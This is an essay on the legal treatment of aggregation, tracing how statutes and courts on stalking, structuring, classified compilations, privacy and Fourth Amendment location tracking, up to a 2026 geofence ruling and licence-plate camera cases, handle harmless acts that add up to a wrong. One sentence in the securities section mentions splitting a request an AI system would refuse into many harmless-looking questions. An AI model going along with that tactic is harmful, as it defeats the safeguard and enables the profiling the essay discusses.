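Suppose the man parks opposite 14 Alder Street on Monday evening, watches the house for ten minutes and drives off. He has probably committed no offence. On Wednesday he does it again, and leaves a note under Hendry's windscreen wiper wishing her luck in Saturday's race. Together, the two visits and the note could amount to menacing by stalking under Ohio law. The offence requires a "pattern of conduct", which the statute defines as two or more actions or incidents closely related in time. Through that pattern, the offender must knowingly make the victim believe that he will physically harm her, or cause her mental distress.

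The federal stalking statute covers people who stalk by mail, online or across state lines. It too requires a "course of conduct" of two or more acts, which must show a continuity of purpose. The stalker must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate the victim, or to watch the victim with one of those aims. The law of England and Wales is less demanding about the offender's state of mind. Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, someone commits harassment if he ought to know that his conduct is harassment, and the test is whether a reasonable person with the same information would think so. Conduct towards one person must occur on at least two occasions. In 2012 Parliament added a separate stalking offence, and its listed examples include spying on someone and monitoring their internet use.

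Two incidents are only the minimum, and English judges also look for a real connection between them. In *Lau v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), a man had slapped his girlfriend and, some four months later, threatened her new boyfriend. The court held that this was not a course of conduct. It said that the fewer the incidents and the further apart they are, the less likely they are to count as one. But it added that threats linked by a date, such as those made every year on someone's birthday, might still count.

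The parts can be entirely bland. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered a man who had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Some were menacing, but in one he asked whether she would like anything from the store. (The Court set aside his conviction because the state had not had to prove that he was at least reckless about how threatening his words were.)

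These laws answer the objection that a series of acts can be wrong only if one of the acts is wrong. But they mostly depend on the victim's experience, and people aren't frightened by a file they don't know about. The federal statute extends to conduct that would be expected to cause substantial distress, so it could perhaps cover a stalker whom Hendry hasn't noticed yet. It would not cover the man who read her file out of curiosity and burned it, since he never meant to harass or intimidate her.

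### No particular day

Abner Morgan, a black electrician, worked for the railway company Amtrak from 1990 to 1995. He alleged that managers told racial jokes and used racial epithets throughout that time. Federal law gave him 300 days to file a charge after an "unlawful employment practice", and much of the conduct he complained about fell outside that period. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court therefore had to decide when a practice made up of many acts takes place.

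The justices treated two kinds of complaint differently. A dismissal or a refused promotion is a discrete act with its own deadline, and all nine agreed that a worker can't make a late complaint timely by linking it to a recent one. A hostile workplace "cannot be said to occur on any particular day", and five justices held that if one contributing act falls within the 300-day filing period, a court may consider the whole period of hostility in deciding whether the employer is liable.

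The majority gave an example in which acts contribute to a hostile workplace on days 1 to 100, and the next act comes on day 401. If the last act is part of the same hostility as the earlier ones, the worker can claim for all of them. If it is unrelated, or if the employer did something in between that ended the earlier hostility, the worker can't use it to claim for the earlier acts. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters on this point, would have treated each day of exposure as a separate occurrence and let workers recover only for the days inside the deadline.

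Nobody has to identify the joke that made Amtrak's workshop a hostile workplace. Courts look at how frequent and severe the conduct was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and how much it interfered with the victim's work. They can also combine acts by several managers, because the employer is responsible for all of them. By the same reasoning, a company that compiled a file on Hendry could hardly defend itself by saying that each department had looked up only one fact.

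The comparison is also weaker because each racial joke is objectionable, even if it is too minor to sue over on its own, whereas reading a race result is not objectionable at all. *Morgan* helps answer the complaint that no single act can be blamed, but it doesn't explain how acts with nothing wrong in them can amount to a wrong.

### Deposits just under the limit

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Depositing $9,000 today and another $9,000 tomorrow is ordinarily legal, but federal law makes it a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money was honestly earned.

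Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino in Reno $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a payment in cash but not one by cashier's cheque. He went from bank to bank, buying a cheque for less than $10,000 at each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) because the government hadn't proved he knew that splitting up the cash this way was illegal. Congress changed the law later that year, so prosecutors now need to prove only that someone meant to avoid the report.

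A shopkeeper who happens to take in $9,000 a day and deposits it every evening commits no crime. Her bank statement could be identical to a guilty customer's, much as the biographer's file matched the stalker's. Congress evidently thought that a person's purpose can make this much difference to whether an act is permissible, though Scanlon might doubt it.

A test based on purpose can go wrong when officials have to infer the purpose from the pattern. In 2013 the IRS seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small cash-only restaurant in Iowa. She had kept her deposits below $10,000 because her mother had told her that this saved the bank paperwork. She was never charged with a crime, and the IRS eventually returned the money. In 2019 Congress barred the IRS from seizing money over split deposits unless the money came from an illegal source or the deposits were meant to hide some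 other crime.

### Secrets made of unclassified facts

The US government has a rule against aggregation that applies directly to information and protects the government's own secrets. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if the items together reveal "an additional association or relationship". That association must meet the ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

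A naval base might, for instance, keep three unclassified lists: tugboat bookings, fresh food deliveries and extra buses for sailors' families. None of them gives the date on which a submarine will sail, but someone with all three might work it out. A longer list of tugboat bookings would not meet the rule just because it was longer. The rule closely fits the earlier example of the hospital timetable, where the secret could also be learned only by combining information.

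The order contains some safeguards. An official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and may not classify anything to hide a violation of the law or spare an agency embarrassment. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the information should stay unclassified, but this rule creates no right that a court can enforce. Authorised holders of the information may challenge its classification, but that section provides no such procedure for outsiders, who are the most likely to object.

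The best-known judicial statement of the idea comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War alleged that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The agency's watchlists had at various times included about 1,200 Americans. The plaintiffs wanted to know whether the NSA had acquired their messages, and argued that a yes or no would reveal nothing about its methods.

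The court called this naive. A foreign government that had written to several of the plaintiffs could compare whose messages the agency had picked up with whose it had missed, and work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. The court wrote that intelligence work was more like constructing a mosaic than managing "a cloak and dagger affair". It quoted the observation in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972) that a fact that looks trivial to the uninformed may look momentous to someone with a broad view, and that courts are poorly equipped to tell the difference. The court upheld the claim of secrecy, so one of the first uses of the mosaic argument was to stop people from finding out whether the government had been collecting information about them. Judges later applied the same metaphor to police surveillance, where it works against the government.

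Officials kept using the argument, and in 1982 William Webster, then director of the FBI, described a test called "Operation Mosaic". According to Judge Williams's later account, the test concerned seemingly innocuous information released under the Freedom of Information Act. When a requester asked for the FBI's files on mosaic theory, the bureau's answer was inadequate, and the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019). Among other things, the FBI had not explained how it knew that certain files had been destroyed.

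In July 2008 the US Navy issued a dozen instructions telling its classifiers to consider whether compilations of information should be classified, because of the volume of data on its networks. The rule on compilations had the same wording then as it does today. The Federation of American Scientists called classifying compilations disputed and open to misuse, because it depends on judgments even more subjective than those in ordinary classification.

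David Pozen made the fullest version of this criticism while he was a law student at Yale. In the abstract of his 2005 article on the theory, reposted by Free Government Information, he calls the theory "essentially valid" but says that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse. He told WNYC Studios that it is nearly impossible to rebut a claim that an unknown adversary might combine a fact with others in an unknown way. The same claim can be made about almost any fact. The worst example he gave was a case in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings after the September 11 attacks without examining the risk in each. The court in that case remarked that it could not see the mosaic.

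Pozen counted only one freedom-of-information case, as of 2005, that the government had lost when it used the mosaic argument. The journalist Josh Gerstein had asked for summary statistics on how often the FBI used warrants that let it delay telling the target. The government said adversaries could adapt if they learned the pattern. The judge examined that claim independently, found it too weak and ordered the release. Pozen acknowledged that the government usually wins national security cases anyway, so its record doesn't prove that the mosaic argument in particular is too powerful.

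He wanted courts to stop treating mosaic claims as special, though not to ignore the agencies' expertise. That seems right, and private people who complain about aggregation should accept the same test. It is a weak argument for either an agency or a private person to say only that someone might combine the information with something else. Hendry passes the test easily because she can name the pages, the order in which someone could combine them and the fact they reveal. An agency may have a good reason not to explain its mosaic in public, but it can usually explain it to a judge in private.

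### A search of every courthouse

Private people did benefit from an aggregation argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI kept criminal-record summaries, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people. A CBS journalist and a press organisation asked for only the public-record information in the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. They argued that because courts and police stations had already disclosed this information, Medico's interest in keeping a summary of it private "approaches zero".

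Judge Sentelle made a similar argument about car journeys two decades later. The Supreme Court rejected this one without dissent. It held that there was a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations all over the country and a computerised summary in one place. The summary would destroy what the government called "practical obscurity", the protection people get because scattered public records are hard to find and combine.

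One of the Court's reasons was that nobody would bother asking the FBI for a summary if its contents were freely available. That shows the summary saves work, but not that the work protected anyone's privacy, and the Court conceded that information often can't be withheld just because it is hard to get. Its better evidence was that Congress had authorised the release of such summaries only to particular recipients, such as banks and nuclear-power companies, and that 47 states substantially restricted the release of theirs. The Court also pointed out that the FBI kept rap sheets until their subjects turned 80, long after most people would have forgotten a minor arrest.

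Under the Freedom of Information Act, a requester's identity and purpose don't matter, so if the FBI releases a rap sheet to CBS, it must also release it to a neighbour, a landlord or a stalker. The Supreme Court therefore held that an agency may refuse a request without weighing the individual case when the subject is a private citizen and the file would reveal nothing about how the government behaves. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed with the result but thought the rule too rigid. He asked what should happen if a rap sheet showed that a candidate for Congress had a five-year-old conviction for tax fraud.

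The decision is narrower than its language suggests. The Court was interpreting an exemption in one statute, and it noted in a footnote that whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy, or has a constitutional right to privacy, is a different question. The Court did not object to the FBI's compiling the file, and it left CBS free to send reporters to every courthouse. If a machine could search the records at all of them in an afternoon, Medico would have lost much of his practical obscurity without the FBI releasing anything.

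### No trivial data

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had ruled on the act of compiling data six years earlier. West Germany planned a census for April 1983, and the law allowed local authorities to compare the answers with their population registers and use them to correct the registers. After widespread protest, the court suspended the census, and that December it struck down the provisions on comparing and passing on the data. It upheld most of the questionnaire, and the census took place in 1987.

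The court famously held that, under automatic data processing, no piece of data is trivial any longer. A fact's sensitivity depends on why it is collected and what a computer can link it with, as well as on whether it is intimate. An address may be harmless in a directory but revealing beside a list of clinic appointments. The court feared that officials could assemble a more or less complete picture of someone's personality, which that person could neither check nor control. It also feared that people might stay away from a meeting if they expected the state to record their attendance.

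From this the court derived a right to "informational self-determination", the right to decide in principle about the disclosure and use of one's personal data. The court didn't treat the data as property. It said that information about a person also reflects the society around them, so people must accept limits that serve an overriding public interest. But a statute must set those limits, and it must make clear to citizens what the state will use their data for.

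Under the other rules, a court judges a series after it has formed. The German court instead required a justification at the first step, because by the time anyone can see what the data reveal together, the state already has them. This avoids having to find the point at which the series becomes wrongful, but it means that someone must justify collecting even the most trivial fact. That is a reasonable demand on a government with the power to compel answers. It would be much harder to impose on Hendry's neighbour with a camera, and the judgment concerned only the state.

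### A third of Finland's taxpayers

Anyone in Finland can look up how much their neighbours earn, because the law makes basic tax data public. In 2002 the newspaper *Veropörssi* published the income and assets of 1.2 million people, about a third of the country's taxpayers, in alphabetical lists arranged by municipality. A related company later let anyone text in a person's name and receive that person's tax details by text message. The tax authority supplied data electronically only on conditions, so the publishers had paid people to collect it by hand at local tax offices.

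Finland's data-protection authorities banned publication on this scale, and the companies complained that the ban violated their freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights rejected that complaint by 15 votes to 2 in *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017). It accepted that people may rely on their right to privacy even for neutral data, when someone collects and spreads the data in bulk in a form that affects their private lives. It also held that a public interest in letting journalists consult tax records did not automatically mean there was a public interest in publishing them in bulk without any analysis.

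None of the million entries revealed anything that the tax office wouldn't have shown to a visitor, and *Veropörssi* didn't connect anyone's income with their illness or address. It aggregated entries about many people, rather than facts about one person as Hendry's compiler did, and its effect was to make it easier for a curious colleague to look somebody up. The case is therefore good authority on the scale and manner of publication, but gives little guidance on inference. Its emphasis on the lack of analysis even favors profiles, since Hendry's compiler did a good deal of analysis.

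The Strasbourg court held only that Finland was entitled to impose the ban, not that every European country must do so. Finnish newspapers still publish the incomes of top earners every year.

### What analysts may piece together

Securities law has its own mosaic theory, where it works as a defence. A financial analyst might count the lorries leaving a factory, hear from a supplier that orders have slowed, and learn from the company that it has postponed a conference for its sales staff. The last two facts aren't public, but neither would matter much to an ordinary investor on its own. From all three, the analyst may conclude that the next quarter's sales will be terrible, which would matter a great deal. US law generally lets the analyst trade on that conclusion or sell it to clients.

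The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confirmed this in 2000, when it adopted rules to stop companies from favouring selected investors. A company may give an analyst an immaterial fact even if, unknown to the company, that fact completes a mosaic that is material as a whole. But a company may not make important news look immaterial by "breaking it into ostensibly non-material pieces". The defence also fails if one of the pieces was an illegal tip. The hedge-fund manager Raj Rajaratnam argued that his trades were based on mosaic research. Prosecutors played recordings of insiders passing him material secrets, and a jury convicted him in 2011.

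This is a serious counterexample to any general rule against aggregation. The analyst's conclusion is new, valuable and unwelcome to the company, and no single fact revealed it. The law permits this kind of analysis because it helps share prices reflect what companies are worth, and because the company has no general claim against people analyzing its business. But Hendry has an interest in controlling who knows about her illness. Any case for protecting her has to rest on that interest, because the fact that aggregation reveals something new is not enough.

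Securities law also treats people who split a whole differently from those who assemble one. The company that breaks up its bad news resembles Ratzlaf, who split up $100,000 that should have been reported. The analyst assembles scraps, as Hendry's compiler does, so the law on split deposits is a weaker precedent against the compiler than it first appears. It would fit better if he had split a request that an AI system would refuse into a dozen harmless-looking questions.

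### When a machine collects the parts

Four elements do most of the binding in these rules, and they don't apply equally well to machines.

| Binding element | Where it matters | Who decides | When a machine collects the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Split deposits, federal stalking law | Usually a jury | Depends on the person who set the task |
| Effect on one victim | Harassment, hostile workplaces | Judge or jury | Often missing while the victim knows nothing |
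| New association revealed | Classified compilations | Government officials, with deference from courts | Can arise without anyone intending it |
| Scale of publication | Finnish tax lists | Regulators, then courts | Missing if nobody publishes the result |

The rules show that a series of lawful acts can be unlawful, but they don't establish that machine observation is unlawful or that it wrongs anyone. The lawyer Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, points out that nobody disputes the theory as a statement of fact, and that the controversy starts when someone uses it to justify withholding information, silencing people or collecting more data. Each rule that restricts a series depends on some further interest, such as a worker's equal treatment or a patient's privacy.

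Acts are harder to count when software performs them. A user who types one sentence about Hendry may set off sixty searches in five minutes. A court could count these as sixty acts or as one, and English harassment law, which requires two occasions, might not apply to a single session. Intent is easier to assess, because the user's purpose can link the searches even if the user never saw them. The company that built the agent, however, may have had no purpose concerning Hendry.

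A new association can arise without anyone intending it. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that at a Pentagon conference in February 2024, an audience member asked Xavier Lugo, who led the Defense Department's task force on generative AI, about language models that might unintentionally reveal classified information by combining unclassified data. Lugo remarked on how popular the question was. The existing rule could cover such a compilation whether a person or a model made it, but somebody would have to notice what it revealed. ISOO (2026), a notice from the office that oversees classification, confirms that the 2009 order applies to AI systems and bars staff from entering classified information into systems connected to the internet. It gives no specific guidance on unclassified items that a model might combine.

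Training a model on much of the web fits these precedents less well than compiling a profile does. The developer is not usually targeting Hendry, and copying her forum posts has no effect that she would notice. The Finnish case would become relevant if the finished model gave out people's records on request, as the text-message service did.

The stranger who read and burned Hendry's file combined harmless facts to reveal a guarded one. He meant her no harm, caused her no distress and published nothing. The rule on classified compilations describes this most closely, but it protects the government, not her.

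## When police observation becomes a search

Carol Hendry could appeal to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution if a sheriff's deputy had compiled the file on her. The amendment protects private people from unreasonable searches. A search is a government intrusion on a protected privacy or property interest. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a bugged phone booth, those interests have included any expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police may conduct a search if they have a justification, which a judge must usually approve in advance by issuing a warrant.

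Anyone may watch a car on a public road, so a deputy who does so is not searching. Courts have argued for four decades about whether this is still true when a machine tracks the car for a month. Under the mosaic theory, police acts that are not searches individually can together amount to a search. Under the rival sequential approach, courts judge each investigative step on its own, so repeating a permissible observation does not turn it into a search. The leading case is now the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which police had obtained only two hours of a man's phone location data. The Court held that this was a search, but it is hard to say whether it accepted the mosaic theory.

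### From a beeper to a GPS tracker

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the car that carried it from Minnesota to a cabin in Wisconsin. They lost the car on the way and found it again with a receiver in a helicopter. The Supreme Court held that tracking the car this way was not a search. A driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements from one place to another, and the officers could have learned everything the beeper revealed about the journey by keeping the car in sight.

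Knotts, who owned the cabin, warned that the same reasoning would allow round-the-clock surveillance of anyone in the country. The Court answered that if such dragnets ever appeared, "different constitutional principles" might apply. Lawyers on both sides still cite the case, either for the surveillance it allowed or for the question it left open about dragnets.

GPS trackers raised the question again in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), which concerned the four weeks of tracking that Judge Sentelle would later describe as a sum of zeros. The D.C. Circuit held that the tracking was a search, although every journey was public. It reasoned that no stranger sees all of another person's journeys for a month, so Antoine Jones had exposed each journey without exposing the whole month of them to anyone. The court also thought that the whole month revealed things that single journeys did not, such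 as what a person does repeatedly and what he never does. For example, one trip to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a trip to a baby shop a few weeks later suggests that she may be pregnant.

The prosecutors had helped to prove this point at trial by relying on the pattern of Jones's movements over the month, rather than on any one trip, to tie him to a cocaine business. The judges took their mosaic metaphor from the national-security cases.

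The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but on the simpler ground that the police had physically attached the tracker to Jones's Jeep. Five justices, in two separate opinions, accepted that long-term tracking would be a search even without the trespass. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, argued that in the past a month of constant surveillance would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so people reasonably assumed that the police would not do it in an ordinary case. He thought the tracking had surely become a search before the four weeks were up, but declined to say when. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, whose view was closer to that of the judges in *Maynard*, worried about what the government could learn by recording and combining people's movements.

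Alito's argument is about the cost of surveillance, while *Maynard*'s is about the information it reveals. Like other arguments from expectations, Alito's weakens as surveillance gets cheaper and people come to expect less privacy. The US Supreme Court has since addressed this by using the privacy people had before a new device existed as the baseline, so that police should not gain access to something merely because the device has made it easy to collect. This stops expectations from shrinking, but judges must estimate what that earlier level of privacy was.

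### Phone records and aerial photographs

Police got Timothy Carpenter's phone company records without a warrant. The records showed that his phone had connected to masts near a string of Radio Shack robberies when each one took place. The government had a strong precedent in the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a business. The Supreme Court had applied it to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979.

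In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), five justices held that seven days of these location records were protected anyway. They reasoned that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", and that they don't share their location with a phone company in the ordinary sense, because people need phones to get by. The records also let police trace the past movements of people whom nobody had suspected at the time. The government objected that the records were too imprecise to place Carpenter at a robbery without further inference. The Court replied that the Fourth Amendment still applies when police infer information they weren't free to find out directly.

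The seven-day figure is less firm than it appears. One company had given police 127 days of records. Police had ordered seven days from another company, which produced only two. The Court based its seven-day holding on the length of that order and left open whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without conducting a search. The threshold therefore already depended more on how much police had requested than on what they had learned.

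In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company to fly planes over the city for about twelve hours a day, photographing some 90% of it every second. Each person appeared as a single pixel. The company kept the pictures for 45 days, and when a crime occurred its analysts could trace where the people at the scene had come from and where they went next. The analysts could also check these movements against street cameras and licence-plate readers.

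In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, ruled eight to seven against Baltimore's aerial surveillance programme. The dissenters argued that people appeared only as unidentifiable pixels and that every track ended at nightfall. The majority thought analysts could often link one day's track to the next, because most people start and end the day at home. Repeated tracks from the same address also soon reveal who the person is.

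The planes recorded nothing indoors, and the police meant to look only at tracks connected with particular crimes. The majority still considered what the police could work out from the whole archive. This departed from *Maynard*, where the police had followed one man for a month. In the Baltimore case, the judges treated the collection as the source of the problem, more than any single use of it.

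### Two hours around a credit union

At about 4:50 p.m. on 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint and left with $195,000. Security footage showed him approaching from the corner of the church next door, apparently talking on a phone. More than three weeks later the police still had no suspect, so they asked a magistrate for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to reveal whose phones were inside a given area at a given time.

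Google's Location History service had over 500 million users. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The search had three steps. Google first gave the police records, without names, of every phone within 150 metres of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. The records covered 19 users. The officers chose nine, and Google supplied two hours of each one's movements, including those outside that radius. The officers then chose three of the nine and learned their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential district straight afterwards.

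The warrant gave the officers no criteria for choosing whose fuller data to obtain. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out that they first wanted it for all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The records for the nine they chose included trips to and from private homes, a school and a hospital.

Chatrie tried to have the evidence excluded. The trial judge thought the warrant was unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit held that obtaining two hours of data was not a search. When the full court reconsidered, its judges split seven to seven on that point.

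The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He would have asked whether the records were Chatrie's property. He thought they were, because under Google's terms they were the user's information and Chatrie could edit or delete them. Justices Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

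The ruling may not help Chatrie. The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid, and prosecutors can still make the good-faith argument. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged that court to find the warrant too broad. Google moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and told the justices that it can no longer answer such warrants. Alito complained that the Court was ruling on an obsolete technique.

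### Why two hours were enough

The government mainly argued that two hours is too short to reveal much about anyone's life. It pointed out that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went.

Kagan disagreed about the facts. Most people would want to keep even one visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer private. Unlike a GPS tracker on one car, Location History also lets police start with a place, such as a gun show or a political rally, and see who was there. The hospital timetable supports her, because a single timestamped location already combines place and time. One record from the right corridor at 2:15 on a Thursday afternoon gives both the day and the session, which is enough to reveal Hendry's department.

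Kagan wrote that Fourth Amendment protection has never applied only after an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. In *Katz*, the police had recorded just 18 minutes of conversation. The government conceded that following someone into a home for two hours would probably be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that an officer can't know beforehand what the data will show, and quoted a 1948 decision that in law a search "is good or bad when it starts".

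Her remaining argument about duration concerned the source of the data. The police had selected their two hours from what she called an "all-encompassing database". They could have had any other two hours, for any other user, and hindsight told them which to choose. A short request is therefore mostly a convenience for the police, in her view, and does little to limit their power. (She added in a footnote that any grace period would raise a host of questions about where it ended.)

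The majority also rejected the government's argument that the third-party doctrine applied because Location History, unlike the records in *Carpenter*, was optional and only about a third of Google's account holders had switched it on. Almost everything people do on a smartphone involves switching something on, and the majority said that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn on Location History and had warned Android users that their devices would not work correctly without it. The prompt didn't mention how often Google would record their location.

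Alito thought all this abandoned the limits the Court had set in *Carpenter*. He argued that two hours of movements around a bank were very different from the whole of a person's movements, that the circle was centred on a place open to the public, and that most people manage without the service. He also questioned why phone locations should get more protection than card payments, which can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist just as well. Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had voluntarily disclosed to Google.

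Gorsuch was on Chatrie's side, but he asked the most difficult question. An officer may tail a suspect for two hours without conducting a search, so why is it a search when the police get a record of the same two hours from a computer?

### What is left of the mosaic theory

On one reading of *Chatrie*, which we can call the no-quantity reading, the mosaic theory is finished because the Court no longer requires a minimum quantity of data. On this reading, the location of someone's phone is protected like the inside of a house, so collecting two hours of it is as much a search as collecting two months. The passages about the rug and the 18 minutes support this, as does the remark that a search is good or bad when it starts. That remark seems to rule out the kind of change that happened in *Maynard*, where the tracking was lawful on the first day and had become a search by the twenty-eighth.

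On the other reading, aggregation still makes this a search, but the aggregation is in the database rather than in the request. Obtaining two hours of data counts as a search because the data come from a store of everyone's movements, which Google built by recording locations every two minutes. Nobody assembled a month of Chatrie's movements, but the police could have asked for one. This reading also offers a reply to Gorsuch. The officer in the car has to choose whom to follow before anything happens and can follow only one person at a time, while an officer with the database can wait for a robbery and then pick anyone who was nearby.

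The wording of the opinion slightly favours the no-quantity reading. Kagan presented the point about the rug as more fundamental, and wrote that the approach makes "all the more sense" with a database, as though the database were a supporting reason. The Court's comparison of Location History to a personal journal could also explain the result without aggregation. If a deputy opens Hendry's diary and reads only that she went to the bank, he has searched the diary, even though anyone could have seen her at the bank.

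But the diary comparison can't explain the whole ruling. The majority said that its holding also covered the phone-mast records in *Carpenter*, which aren't like a diary because most people don't know they exist. The private-places argument doesn't fit those records very well either, since the masts placed Carpenter only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. With both kinds of record, a company has automatically collected nearly everyone's movements, and police can look through them afterwards.

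I find no passage in which the justices choose between the two readings, and they didn't have to, because Chatrie wins on both. The database reading accounts for more of what they wrote, but it changes the mosaic theory. That theory was about a series of police acts. Here the police made a few requests to Google, any of which can count as a search by itself, and the Court told the Fourth Circuit to examine the warrant step by step, as the sequential approach would. The many small acts that add up are now Google's location readings, and the objection is less to what the police learned about Chatrie than to their power to learn almost anything about almost anyone.

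### Photographs of a public road

The two readings give different results for licence-plate cameras, because a phone goes indoors with its owner and a plate camera records only what is on the road. These cameras photograph each passing car, and software reads the plate and stores it with the time and place. The best-known supplier is Flock Safety, whose customers can search one another's records across state lines.

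If the no-quantity reading is right, a Fourth Amendment challenge to the cameras would probably fail. Under *Knotts*, a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy in one journey on a public road, and if quantity never matters, taking ten thousand photographs of public roads is no more a search than taking one. If *Chatrie* ended the mosaic theory, drivers would therefore have less protection against the cameras. On the database reading, whether there is a search depends on how much of people's movements the stored photographs cover.

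Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 Flock cameras. Two drivers sued the city. One of them, a retired Navy veteran named Lee Schmidt, learned that the cameras had logged his car 526 times between mid-February and early July 2025. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. According to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Court Upholds Norfolk's 176 Flock Cameras as Constitutional* (2026), the court warned that adding more cameras could change the result. The Institute, which represents the drivers, is appealing to the Fourth Circuit, where the Baltimore decision is binding. The highest court in Massachusetts took a similar approach in 2020, when it held that four cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod were too few to make a search, but that enough cameras in enough places would make one.

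The Norfolk judge ruled five months before *Chatrie*. Under the no-quantity reading, his approach is out of date because he asked whether the surveillance went too far. I think it survives under the database reading, because he tested the reach of the network rather than the length of any one request, and a network can be far from all-encompassing. If the appeal judges accept that distinction, Norfolk could still win, but it would have to show how little its cameras capture.

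The first ruling against the cameras after *Chatrie* came from Oklahoma in early October 2026. A sheriff's deputy had looked up a car on the highway for no apparent reason except its California plate. The query returned a month of location data, with more than fifty sightings in several states (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Judge Sara Hill called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance" and suppressed the evidence from the deputy's query. Flock told reporters that most courts had ruled the other way, and it expects a higher court to overturn the ruling (Constantin, 2026, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*).

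In late November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected Hill's reasoning. He relied on the old rule about public roads and described what the police had obtained as "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time". The cameras record a car only when it passes one of them. Hill had compared the growing network to a fleet of drones hovering over a city, but Lewis said he had to rule on the current facts and not speculate about what Flock might be able to do later.

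Lewis is right that the records are sparse, at least next to a phone's.

| Records | Sightings per day | Precision | Follows people indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Location History (*Chatrie*) | About 720 | About 20 metres | Yes, sometimes to the floor |
| Phone-mast records (*Carpenter*) | About 101 | An eighth of a square mile to four square miles | Yes, but only roughly |
| Norfolk's cameras (Schmidt's car) | About 4 | The camera's exact location | No |
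| Flock records in the Oklahoma case | About 2 | The camera's exact location | No |

But the daily averages can mislead. At one reading every two minutes, the two hours of data on Chatrie would contain about sixty points, close to the number of sightings the Oklahoma deputy got. Chatrie's points trace one afternoon in detail, while the driver's fifty or more sightings were spread over a month and several states. It isn't obvious which set would reveal more about a person. Only the month of sightings could show, for example, that someone drives to the same town every Thursday.

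The indoor column provides the better argument for plate cameras. Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* stresses that the Court was not considering plate readers and that phone data follows people into their homes. Both points are true, and Kagan did distinguish *Knotts* partly because the beeper had tracked a car on public roads. But the GPS tracker in *Jones* was also on a car, and the planes over Baltimore recorded only what was outdoors. In *Carpenter*, the Court approved the view of the five justices in *Jones* even though the movements were public. A judge who cites *Knotts* to say that no amount of watching on public roads can be a search has to explain why those cases don't show otherwise.

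Lewis's refusal to speculate is also only partly right. In *Carpenter* the Court said that a rule must take account of more advanced systems already in use or in development, so a judge may consider cameras that a city has already ordered, though perhaps not drones over every street.

Hill's ruling is a weaker test of the database reading than it seems. The deputy received a whole month of one driver's movements, so Hill could have reached the same result from *Maynard* alone. *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case from Cleveland, would test the reading better. The police knew the make, model and colour of the robber's car but not its plate, so they ran an open-ended search of two plate databases and found a car that had been near several of the robberies. Like the officers in *Chatrie*, they retrieved a small part of a very large store of data and started with the crime instead of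 a suspect.

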